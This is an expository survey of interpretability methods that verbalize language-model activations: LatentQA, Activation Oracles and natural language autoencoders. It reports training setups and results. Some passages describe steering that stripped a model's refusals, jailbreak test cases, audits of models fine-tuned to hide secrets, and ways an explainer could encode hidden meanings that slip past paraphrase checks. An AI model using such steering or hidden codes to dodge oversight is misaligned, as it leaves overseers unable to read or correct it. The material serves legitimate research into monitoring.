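Only LIT was significantly better than no steering on both measures. But its lead over DPO was within the margins of error, and the steered model still preferred the stereotype in about 61% of pairs. In a test of sentiment, scored from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), LIT was better than RepE at making text negative (2.41 against 2.52) but worse at making it positive (2.83 against 3.19).

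The more dramatic results have weaker comparisons. When steered to love the Golden Gate Bridge, the model suggested spending ten dollars at the bridge's toll plaza, while a RepE vector for the same trait produced puns and then gibberish. When steered toward the persona of a rogue biologist, chemist or hacker, the model gave harmful answers to all 30 harmful requests and to 87% of 30 harmless ones, while the unsteered model gave no harmful answers. This shows that steering through the verbalizer can remove a model's refusals. But Pan and colleagues tried no other kind of fine-tuning in this experiment, so we can't tell whether it does this better than simpler training would.

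### Verbalizers that report beliefs about the user

Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the verbalizers that came next had a narrower purpose. The correct answers used to train them also came from sources closer to the target model's behavior than a written instruction is.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained verbalizers to state what a model assumes about its user. The model's assumption may be wrong, so they define the verbalizer's correct answer by the model's behavior. If someone asks where to renew a driver's license and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

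A later dataset pairs system prompts that reveal one of 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises, with user messages whose answers should depend on that attribute, such as how many calories to eat. The target model replied to these prompts, and a judge model inferred from each reply which value of the attribute the target had assumed. An example stayed in the dataset only if the judge rated the correct value most probable and the system prompt had made that value more probable than it was without one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this left 78,964 of 399,232 examples. Some of the discarded replies probably had no reason to mention the attribute, but the failure of about four fifths is still striking because the original LatentQA data had no such filter.

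Choi and colleagues then tested the verbalizer on PRISM, a set of real conversations with information about the users. It identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when they asked the target directly. It matched the target's revealed belief about the user's gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' real genders. With the 70-billion-weight model, the verbalizer was right only 47% of the time, but the model's own answers to direct questions were right at most 26% of the time.

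*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained model. Choi and colleagues instead trained their own verbalizer on Pan and colleagues' original LatentQA data. This verbalizer identified nearly all attributes correctly when users described themselves in stereotypical terms, and was about as accurate on PRISM as the specialized verbalizer.

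A verbalizer that reads activations accurately can still steer poorly. Choi and colleagues used the gradient to edit the activations in 20 small steps, until the verbalizer output a different attribute, and then put the edited activations back into the target. When the verbalizer read layer 15 and received its input at layer 0, its answer changed but the target's behavior mostly didn't. A verbalizer that read the residual stream at every layer, with each layer's activations injected at the same layer, steered much better, although it was no more accurate at reading. The verbalizer trained on the original LatentQA data was also worse at steering. An edit can therefore change the verbalizer's answer without changing what the target relies on, much as a probe can detect a concept along a direction that barely steers.

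A different experiment gives better evidence that the answers depend on the activations. Choi and colleagues searched for neurons that influence which country the target assigns to a user, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. When they turned up the France neurons, the target became more likely to write "France", and the verbalizer's answer shifted with it. The user's message stayed the same, so a verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would not have changed its answer. Both designs passed this test, though only for neurons hand-picked for their strong influence.

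Explicit statements in a system prompt may be a poor substitute for the subtle cues in ordinary conversation. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on explicit cues in three models, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. The paper's method, which learns a compact representation of the user that researchers can read and edit, scored about 0.7 on natural conversations.

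### Training on the results of interpretability experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the correct answers from other interpretability methods. They trained models for three tasks:

- **Describing a feature.** The model receives an SAE feature's direction and has to say what kind of text activates it. The correct answers are existing labels.
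- **Predicting the result of activation patching.** The target completes "Paris is the capital of" after researchers replace one token's activations in a block of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The trained model has to predict whether the output changes, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of removing a hint.** The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The trained model has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

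The main hypothesis, called privileged access, is that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. The target model was Llama-3.1-8B for the first task and Qwen3-8B for the others. Feature scores are a judge's ratings of similarity to the existing label, scaled to 100. The other scores are percentages of fully correct predictions.

| Task | Trained copy of the target | A different trained model | Untrained copy |
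|---|---|---|---|
| Describing features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting patching results | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predicting the effect of a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The copy does best each time, but this may have more to do with its activations being similar to the target's than with it being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the target, described the target's features just as well (77.0). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained a mapping to align the two models' activations. The hint task involves no injected activation, so a copy of the target could also succeed without reading an internal state, by working out what it would answer itself and reporting that, which is still a useful ability.

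The benefit of training on features carried over only partly to ordinary activations. To score a description of an activation, a second model uses the description to predict which tokens should match the vector most strongly. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual pattern, again scaled to 100. The trained copy scored 49.7, and the untrained one scored 43.3 at the best of five vector sizes. Qwen3-8B, which had come close to the trained copy on features, scored 21.1. A verbalizer meant for full activations should probably be trained on them.

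### Predictive Concept Decoders

LatentQA's answers come from a language model whose own workings are opaque, so it is hard to check what an answer is based on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, addressed this by forcing the information through a narrow channel. An encoder compares each activation a with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

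a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

W_enc contains the directions, b is a learned offset, and W_emb turns the remaining scores back into a vector of the original length. The verbalizer receives a′ and a question, but not the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its choice of concepts can't depend on it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* says this design is meant to keep the answers grounded in the target's representations. The concepts are labeled automatically, as SAE features are, so a person can look up which ones were active for a given answer.

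Most of the training uses no questions. Huang and colleagues split web text into stretches of 16 tokens. The target processes two consecutive stretches, the encoder compresses its activations for the second, and the verbalizer predicts the third from the result. They trained the encoder and verbalizer together on 72 million tokens, then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the verbalizer on Choi and colleagues' questions about users. On attributes it hadn't trained on, the verbalizer was about as accurate as a LatentQA verbalizer that received the full activations.

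The verbalizer's performance on stranger cases was uneven. In one test, jailbreaks got Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give dangerous instructions, and each method had to say what the assistant was thinking about. When the jailbreak presented the request as a dream, the verbalizer named the harmful action 50% of the time, while every method outside this family stayed below 30%. But with a more convoluted jailbreak, removing the bottleneck after training more than tripled the verbalizer's success rate, so the 16 concepts had left out something important. In another test, the user's message included a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked about it, the target typically made up a clever trick. The verbalizer without its bottleneck reported the shortcut most often, with LatentQA close behind. All of this information was in the prompt, so these tests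 mainly show that verbalizers can report things the target misreports.

The readable concepts can help check surprising answers, but the strength of the evidence they provide varies. When the target refused harmful requests, the verbalizer cited legal liability about half the time, whereas the target usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts. But that label also mentions full stops and references to future events, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often the concept is active for harmless requests. The match between the label and the verbalizer's answer is therefore weak evidence about why the target refused.

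The evidence was stronger for arithmetic. The target often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and times and dates appeared in about 30% of the verbalizer's answers about such questions. Date-related concepts were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error, which is causal evidence independent of the verbalizer. The labels still show only part of what the verbalizer receives. It gets 16 concepts for every token, each with its own strength, so a 50-token message can supply 800 numbers, and an answer may depend on patterns among them that no label describes.

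## What do Activation Oracles add to LatentQA?

Unlike the developers of most earlier verbalizers, Karvonen and colleagues wanted one that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike any in its training. They published their Activation Oracles in December 2025 and presented them at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. An oracle is usually a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, a design close to that of Pan and colleagues' verbalizer. The main difference is the training data, which consists of about a million examples of three quite different kinds.

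### How the oracle receives activations

The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary language. For three activations from layer 18, recorded while the target model processed a movie review, the prompt would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first three question marks are the placeholders. A user can supply a single activation or one for every token of a text. The oracle also accepts other vectors, such as the difference between two models' activations on the same prompt.

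The injection takes place after the oracle's second layer, whichever layer the activations came from. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the vector from the target model, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its norm keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same norm as h. This is called norm-matched injection. Suppose h = (3, 4), which has norm 5, and v = (0, 2), which has norm 2. Then v / ‖v‖ = (0, 1), the formula adds (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9).

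If v were (0, 200), the result would still be (3, 9). Users therefore don't have to search for a suitable vector size, as they do with an untrained model. But the oracle gets no information about the original vector's length. If fine-tuning barely changed an activation, the tiny difference between the two models' activations still reaches the oracle at full size, and the oracle may describe it as though it were important.

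Pan and colleagues replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the norm of the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, just before injection, grew 20-fold during training with injection after the first layer and 100,000-fold with injection after the second. This may be because replacement discards h, so nothing in the training keeps it from growing. With addition, h remains part of the sum that later layers receive.

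They preferred the second layer because it lowered the training loss for Llama-3.3-70B by about 10%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the two layers gave about the same loss.

### A million training examples

| Kind of example | Number | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Up to 50 tokens that came before or after the activations |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | The answer to a question such as "Is this statement true?" |
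| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answers about the assistant's instructions, from Pan and colleagues' dataset |

Context prediction needs no labels, because the answer is part of the text. The oracle receives the activations at some tokens in a passage and has to write tokens that come before or after them. For example, if the target model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the capital of France", the oracle might receive only the activation at "in" and have to write either "The Eiffel Tower is" or "Paris, the capital of France". Half of the passages come from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots.

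Half of these examples train the oracle to recover earlier text from activations. This is useful, but it makes the oracle's later answers harder to interpret. The oracle may recover the text and answer from that alone, a shortcut known as text inversion, even though the user wanted to know how the target model understood the text.

The classification examples come from seven existing datasets, on topics such as the sentiment of a review, the tense of a sentence and whether one sentence contradicts another. Two thirds of the examples give the oracle only one activation, because an oracle that receives a whole sentence's activations could often reconstruct the sentence and classify it without help from the target model. Karvonen and colleagues pick this activation at random from near the end of the text. When they always used the same position, the oracle generalized poorly to other positions.

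The activations come from layers 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the target model. On classification questions, the oracles did about as well at depths of 33% and 66%, which were not in the training data. They did much worse in the first tenth of the model. Most of the tests below use the middle layer.

Training covers about 65 million tokens. It took 90 hours of computing on H200 chips for Llama-3.3-70B and 10 hours on the older H100 for Qwen3-8B. The researchers compute activations during training to avoid storing huge numbers of them. They switch the adapter off to run the target model, then switch it on again to train the oracle.

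Other researchers reused the recipe for *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), training an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B on the same mix of data in about 36 hours on a single B200. They had to adjust the recipe because three quarters of the layers that move information between tokens in this model use a different mechanism from ordinary attention. The original code would have left those layers without an adapter, and the training loss would have stayed too high.

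### Tests outside the training data

Karvonen and colleagues first tested the oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training. The oracle received one activation from near the end of each text and a question such as "Is this headline about Barack Obama?" or "Is this text written in English?" Trained oracles did clearly better than untrained models, which were close to chance, but the researchers suspect that the untrained models mostly struggled with the prompt format. Some of the new tasks, such as identifying a headline about Obama or the sex of a historical figure, also resemble training questions about whether a text mentions a given name or is about a man.

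PersonaQA is more demanding, because the answers exist only in the weights of a fine-tuned model. The test comes from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, in which LatentQA verbalizers scored close to chance. For their own version, Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a home country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game, and shuffled these attributes so that they can't be guessed from a name. Ahmed Hassan, for example, might come from Italy and like jollof rice, sangria and cricket. They then fine-tuned the target model on 500 short biographies and interviews for each person.

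In the test, the fine-tuned model processes only "My name is Ahmed Hassan". The oracle receives the activations and has to answer a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?" Its weights come from the original model, which wasn't trained on the biographies. Even if the oracle recovers the name from the activations, it therefore can't supply the food from its own knowledge, as a verbalizer could with Italy and the euro. A correct answer is either a lucky guess or based on information from the fine-tuned model.

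On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training data. Guessing would achieve roughly 5%, because often only three to five of the 100 people share a given attribute. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, reached 35%, but Haiku oracles trained on less varied data scored about the same. The Haiku oracles also differed from the others because their developers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, replaced activations instead of adding to them, and read only one middle layer, so it is hard to say why Haiku's score was higher.

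An accuracy of 14% is low, but nobody knows how high a perfect oracle would score. Too few people share each attribute to train linear probes for comparison, and on a related dataset probes reached only 25%. The fine-tuned models also used the facts inconsistently, answering more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On the yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen oracles did better than the fine-tuned models whose activations they received. A model's activations can apparently contain a fact that the model fails to use when asked about it in an unfamiliar way.

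Activation Oracles also uses oracles to audit models that had acquired secrets or harmful tendencies through fine-tuning. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tasks.

### Oracles trained on a model that already has the trait

In all of these tests, Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on the model before it acquired the hidden facts or behavior. An oracle trained on a model that already has them can be worse at detecting them. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and coauthors trained oracles on two versions of the open model OLMo-2, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other model's fixation but was worse at detecting its own model's. The same pattern appeared with 20 models that each had a secret word. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes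 blind spots for particular concepts in Qwen3-8B oracles trained on the activations of secret-word models.

The cause may be that every activation in the training data carries a trace of Italian food, whatever the text is about. Such a trace wouldn't help predict the right answers, so the oracle would learn to ignore it. This is awkward for anyone who wants to audit a finished model but has no earlier version without the trait.

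### More data or more varied data?

Karvonen and colleagues compared four amounts of training: none, system-prompt questions only, those plus classification, and all three kinds of data. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error in the other two. But each step added more examples as well as a new kind of example. To separate the two effects, they trained three oracles for Qwen3-8B:

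- one on 400,000 system-prompt and classification questions
- one on 400,000 examples of all three kinds, 60% of which were context prediction
- one on the full million examples.

With the total fixed at 400,000 training examples, adding context prediction improved most scores, even though it cut the number of questions from 400,000 to 160,000. Using the full million examples improved them further. Both the amount and the variety of data seem to help, at least for this model. But the experiment increased variety only by adding context prediction, so the apparent benefit of variety might come from that particular task.

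Varied data also made training less sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. When Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on system-prompt questions alone, accuracy at naming a user's gender was 91% with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. With the full mixture of training data, most learning rates gave similar results.

Adding another kind of data doesn't always help. Activation Oracles also tests oracles trained on about 45,000 SAE features with automatically written descriptions. These oracles got better at describing features, but they barely improved on the audits and sometimes did slightly worse. The final recipe therefore leaves this data out.

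### The improved recipe

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) found that oracles trained this way still gave answers that were often too vague to be wrong, and that they made things up when pressed for details. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attributed these problems partly to the training data and made four changes to the training method.

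**Questions about what comes next.** Bauer and colleagues think many of the system-prompt questions have answers the oracle can't find in the activations. Training on them rewards guessing. The questions are also about details of a prompt, while users often want to know about the model's reasoning. The new dataset starts from the target model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits this text in two and writes a question about the second part. It should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that part.

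Suppose a model has written down two ways to solve an equation and is about to choose one. "Which method will the model use?" would be a good question, because the text so far mentions both methods, while the activations may already indicate which one it will choose. The oracle receives only the activations from that text, and the answer comes from what the model writes next. One weakness of this approach is that Sonnet can't inspect the activations, so it has to judge which questions could be answered from them without seeing them.

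For context prediction, Bauer and colleagues use reasoning that the target model wrote itself, known as on-policy text. To continue a web page, an oracle mostly needs to know the text so far. When the target writes the text itself, its activations should contain more information about what comes next. Most users will also want to study text the target has written.

**More layers.** A single layer 62% of the way through Qwen3-8B worked better than one in the middle, and five neighboring layers together worked better still. Each extra layer slows training by adding activations to the prompt. Most of the benefit comes from choosing a layer somewhat past the middle, at around 65% depth, rather than from adding layers.

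**Stronger injection.** The injected vector is scaled to twice the norm of the activation it is added to. In the earlier example, the formula would add (0, 10) instead of (0, 5), which gives (3, 14). Bauer and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal is needed because language models don't normally rely so heavily on a single token.

To compare recipes, they built a benchmark called AObench. Its eleven tests include predicting a number in a calculation, predicting the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, and recognizing that a model is about to change its mind. One test gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text, and checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that could only recover those tokens would fail. Other tests score answers for vagueness and unsupported details.

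The overall score is adjusted for chance, so guessing gives about 0. With all four changes, it rose from 0.244 to 0.435. For each change that Bauer and colleagues tested separately, the table shows the gain and its size relative to the total gain.

| Change to the original recipe | Gain on AObench | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | 0.066 | 35% |
| Five later layers | about 0.05 | 26% |
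| Context prediction on the model's own text | 0.030 | 16% |
| All four changes together | 0.191 | 100% |

The remaining quarter or so comes from the stronger injection and from any extra benefit of combining the changes. Bauer and colleagues say the stronger injection alone had a small effect on the overall score, though it raised the score for avoiding hallucinations from 79% to 85%.

The gain from the model's own text is the least certain figure. The new questions are also about text the model wrote, so the two changes overlap. In the experiment, the model's text replaced a set of web pages. Bauer and colleagues say the original recipe used only web pages for context prediction, but Karvonen and colleagues report that half of their examples came from conversations. The improvement over the original data could therefore be smaller.

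The post *building better activation oracles* calls the gains in capability "marginal" and the reduction in vagueness significant. This fits the results, because AObench rewards clear, specific answers as well as correct ones. The specificity score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low, and the post reports that the language model that assigns this score is unreliable at judging specificity. The new questions at first made hallucinations more common, probably because an oracle that makes specific claims has more chances to be wrong, but the other changes more than made up for this.

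The Activation Oracles paper also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the oracle for specific, relevant answers that changed when the activations came from a different context. This improved results on some tests and worsened them on others. The main obstacle was again the judge, which didn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### When an oracle is worth using

Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for complicated, open-ended questions about activations, such as why a model is about to abandon a line of reasoning. The relevant information is often spread over many tokens. On the question about abandoned reasoning, the original oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation, 1.94 with the last 20 and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text, scored about the same as the oracle with 20 activations. The oracle therefore had a modest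 advantage with 50 activations, but a score of 2.10 out of 5 still means that many of its answers were poor.

In many other cases, they say, you can learn as much by reading the model's chain of thought. They expect oracles to be more valuable for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down. For a narrow yes/no question with labeled examples, a linear probe is probably the better choice. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on such tasks, the oracles consistently matched probes but never clearly beat them.

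The Activation Oracles paper also describes an early experiment that trained the same model on the preceding text instead of the activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle, but the paper doesn't consider the result strong evidence. If it held up, oracles would offer little advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still show whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or help compare a fine-tuned model with the original.

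Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-8B's description of the movie *Her*. It contained fourteen details, three of them false. The oracle flagged three details as doubtful, two of which were false, but asking Qwen3-8B about its own claims worked about as well.

A larger comparison in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also favors methods that can use the whole conversation. It tested several ways to detect sycophancy, lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar behavior in Qwen3.6-27B. A newer oracle, which Choi and coauthors trained partly to predict the target's behavior, had an average AUC of 0.796. Asking the assistant directly gave 0.776, and a more capable model that read only the transcript reached 0.828. The best method, at 0.907, was to train Qwen3.6-27B itself to answer questions about the assistant's behavior in a separate role, with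 the full conversation available. These were all yes/no judgments, though, and Bauer and colleagues recommend oracles for other kinds of questions.

An oracle may also infer an answer that the target model never reached. In Anthropic's example, the target's activations represent several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish, and the oracle infers this from the clues. A linear probe is less prone to this error and takes almost no compute to run, but it needs new training data for every property, whereas an oracle can be asked about a new property without further training.

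Someone still has to think of that question, and the oracle's training still depends on answers that come from text. Bauer and colleagues expect natural language autoencoders to be a better starting point for training oracles, because these autoencoders learn to describe activations from the activations themselves.

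## How do natural language autoencoders learn explanations without labels?

Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so researchers can't train a model on correctly labeled examples. LatentQA and Activation Oracles take their training answers from text instead, so their training data cover a narrow range of questions. The verbalizer has to generalize from these questions to the ones people want answered, such as what a model was considering but didn't write.

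In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Researchers can measure the accuracy of a reconstruction without knowing what the activation means.

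The two models together form a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. An SAE also rebuilds activations, but from a list of coefficients instead of a few paragraphs of English.

### The round trip and its score

The verbalizer is a copy of the target model, prompted to explain a vector. The activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder in the prompt. The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target's first ℓ layers, where ℓ is the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

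Both models train to reduce the loss

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation, z is an explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, R(z) is the reconstruction, and E is the average over many activations and explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to norm 1, so the score ignores length and depends only on direction. For two vectors of norm 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. As *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, the error therefore runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction to 2 for a perpendicular vector and 4 for an opposite one.

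The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose that guessing the average gives an error of 0.5, and that the reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.925 with the originals. The loss is 2(1 − 0.925) = 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the FVE would be only 0.2. Activations from one model tend to resemble each other, so reconstructions can have a high cosine similarity with the originals and still be only slightly better than guessing the average.

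### How the two models train

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

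One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, ended in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". In its summary, Claude mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle, the account of a cabinet meeting that should come next, and the unfinished word "Jos". Claude saw only the text, so its summary is a guess about what the target model was computing. After the warm start, the FVE was usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

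The next stage uses no summaries. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Record a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each explanation back into a vector, and compute the squared error.
4. Update the verbalizer to make the explanations with low errors more probable.
5. Update the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same explanations.

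The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, with the explanation as a fixed input and the original activation as the target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and a gradient can't pass back through the choice of a word. Its reward is the negative squared reconstruction error, −‖h − R(z)‖². For the released open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares explanations of the same activation with each other. If four explanations have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2, so GRPO makes the explanation with an error of 0.1 more probable and the one with an error of 0.3 less probable, and leaves the other two roughly unchanged.

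Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by the independent developer ceselder, reports a similar result for an open model, where the FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Why is the text readable at all?

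The loss doesn't require the explanation to be true, or even to be in English. The verbalizer could write gibberish that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs without a warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE went up. The verbalizer could also write out its guess at the passage the activation came from, which would let the reconstructor process that passage again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see explanations that quote the passage, but these are shorter than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer, so the verbalizer can't copy a whole passage.

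Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that a reconstruction score can't reveal whether words have their usual meanings. Suppose a verbalizer writes "penalty" wherever it would have written "reward", and the other way round, and the reconstructor swaps the two words back before reading. Every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is the FVE, but a person who reads the explanations gets the wrong idea each time. In symbols, if V is the verbalizer and σ is any reversible rewriting of texts, then

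(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first.

In practice, the text stays readable because the warm start gives both models ordinary English to begin with, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from it. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the verbalizer's next-token probabilities differ from those it had after the warm start (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The verbalizer can still change how it writes, but only if the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that it would still develop a private code with enough training.

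The researchers tested for hidden codes by rewriting explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. If the verbalizer encoded information in its word choice or the order of its points, a rewrite that preserves the meaning should destroy that information and lower the FVE. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but those edits also remove content, so the larger drop is not clear evidence of a code.

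These tests are good at detecting codes that depend on exact wording. They could miss a code that swaps meanings, such as one that uses "penalty" for reward, because a paraphrase or French translation would still mean penalty and the reconstructor could still decode it as reward.

In a different test, Denamganaï had the reconstructor from one NLA read explanations from another. The reconstructor had never trained with the model that wrote the explanations, so the two couldn't share a private code. It had to pick the true description of a conversation from among similar but false ones by comparing each with the explanation. On explanations from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA, the outside reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own. On explanations from Gemma-3-12B's NLA, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than the outside one when the descriptions kept their original wording, which suggests some private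 conventions. But all the reconstructors did poorly, so the test could easily miss a small advantage.

### How much depends on the warm start?

If reinforcement learning pushes explanations toward the truth, it should correct a bad warm start. Zhang and Turner tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In one version, every summary in the warm start ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its explanations, but stopped within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Explanations have a length limit, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the content of each summary. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of explanations still mentioned the city.

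False summaries had a more lasting effect. Zhang and Turner had Claude write related but false statements about each passage. Another Claude model then judged how many of the trained NLA's claims were true of the passage.

| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

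The two NLAs rebuild activations almost equally well, but one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The rest of their training was the same, so most of the difference in truthfulness must come from the summaries.

Even in the false summaries, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the part of an explanation about the last token matters most for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA to write only this part, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The other claims may also have been false in consistent ways that the reconstructor could learn to use. These results are for one small, older model with a fifth of the usual training text, and Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far fewer false claims. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is further evidence that FVE is a poor measure of truth.

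### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to check whether explanations improve along with reconstruction. One test took activations from transcripts of about 30 multiple-choice questions. A symbol marked one option in each question, either always the correct answer or always a wrong one, and a grader had to tell which from the explanation. Scores on the five tests rose during reinforcement learning across NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

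Some gains were small. On a classification test, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of its ability on that test came from the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests are useful for comparing stages of training, but they don't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

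Longer training can make NLAs better at some tasks and worse at others. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed twelve training runs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps each. Every score they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word that the target had learned to conceal, and at naming a concept that the researchers had injected. Reconstruction also kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at identifying the historical period of a piece of prose, and at mentioning a plausible method for a math problem that the target had to answer without written reasoning.

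Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an explanation has limited space, and that training fills it with whatever best helps to rebuild the activation. A math technique may be very interesting to a person but contribute almost nothing to the vector's direction. If so, the best point to stop training depends on what the NLA is for, and you can't identify it from the FVE.

The writing in the explanations also gets worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reward, originally to reduce the influence of a few very large errors. In informal experiments, training without the logarithm was slower but produced better writing at the same FVE.

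A single layer's activations may also lack information a user wants. For six of the secret words, Bazzani and Mossing found that their original NLA did better with activations from earlier layers than with those from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. They therefore gave a new verbalizer the activations from 28 layers at once, while the reconstructor still rebuilt only those from layer 24. The new verbalizer did better on those six words and about as well or better on the other tests.

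### What training and use cost

Reinforcement learning raised the FVE of the Gemma-3-27B NLA from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. That is about 576 GPU-hours, compared with 90 on newer chips for Karvonen and colleagues' largest oracle. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that an NLA loses little FVE when the target model has been only lightly fine-tuned, so the same NLA can sometimes be used for more than one model.

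Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit for a single transcript, and in longer ones they have to choose which parts to read.

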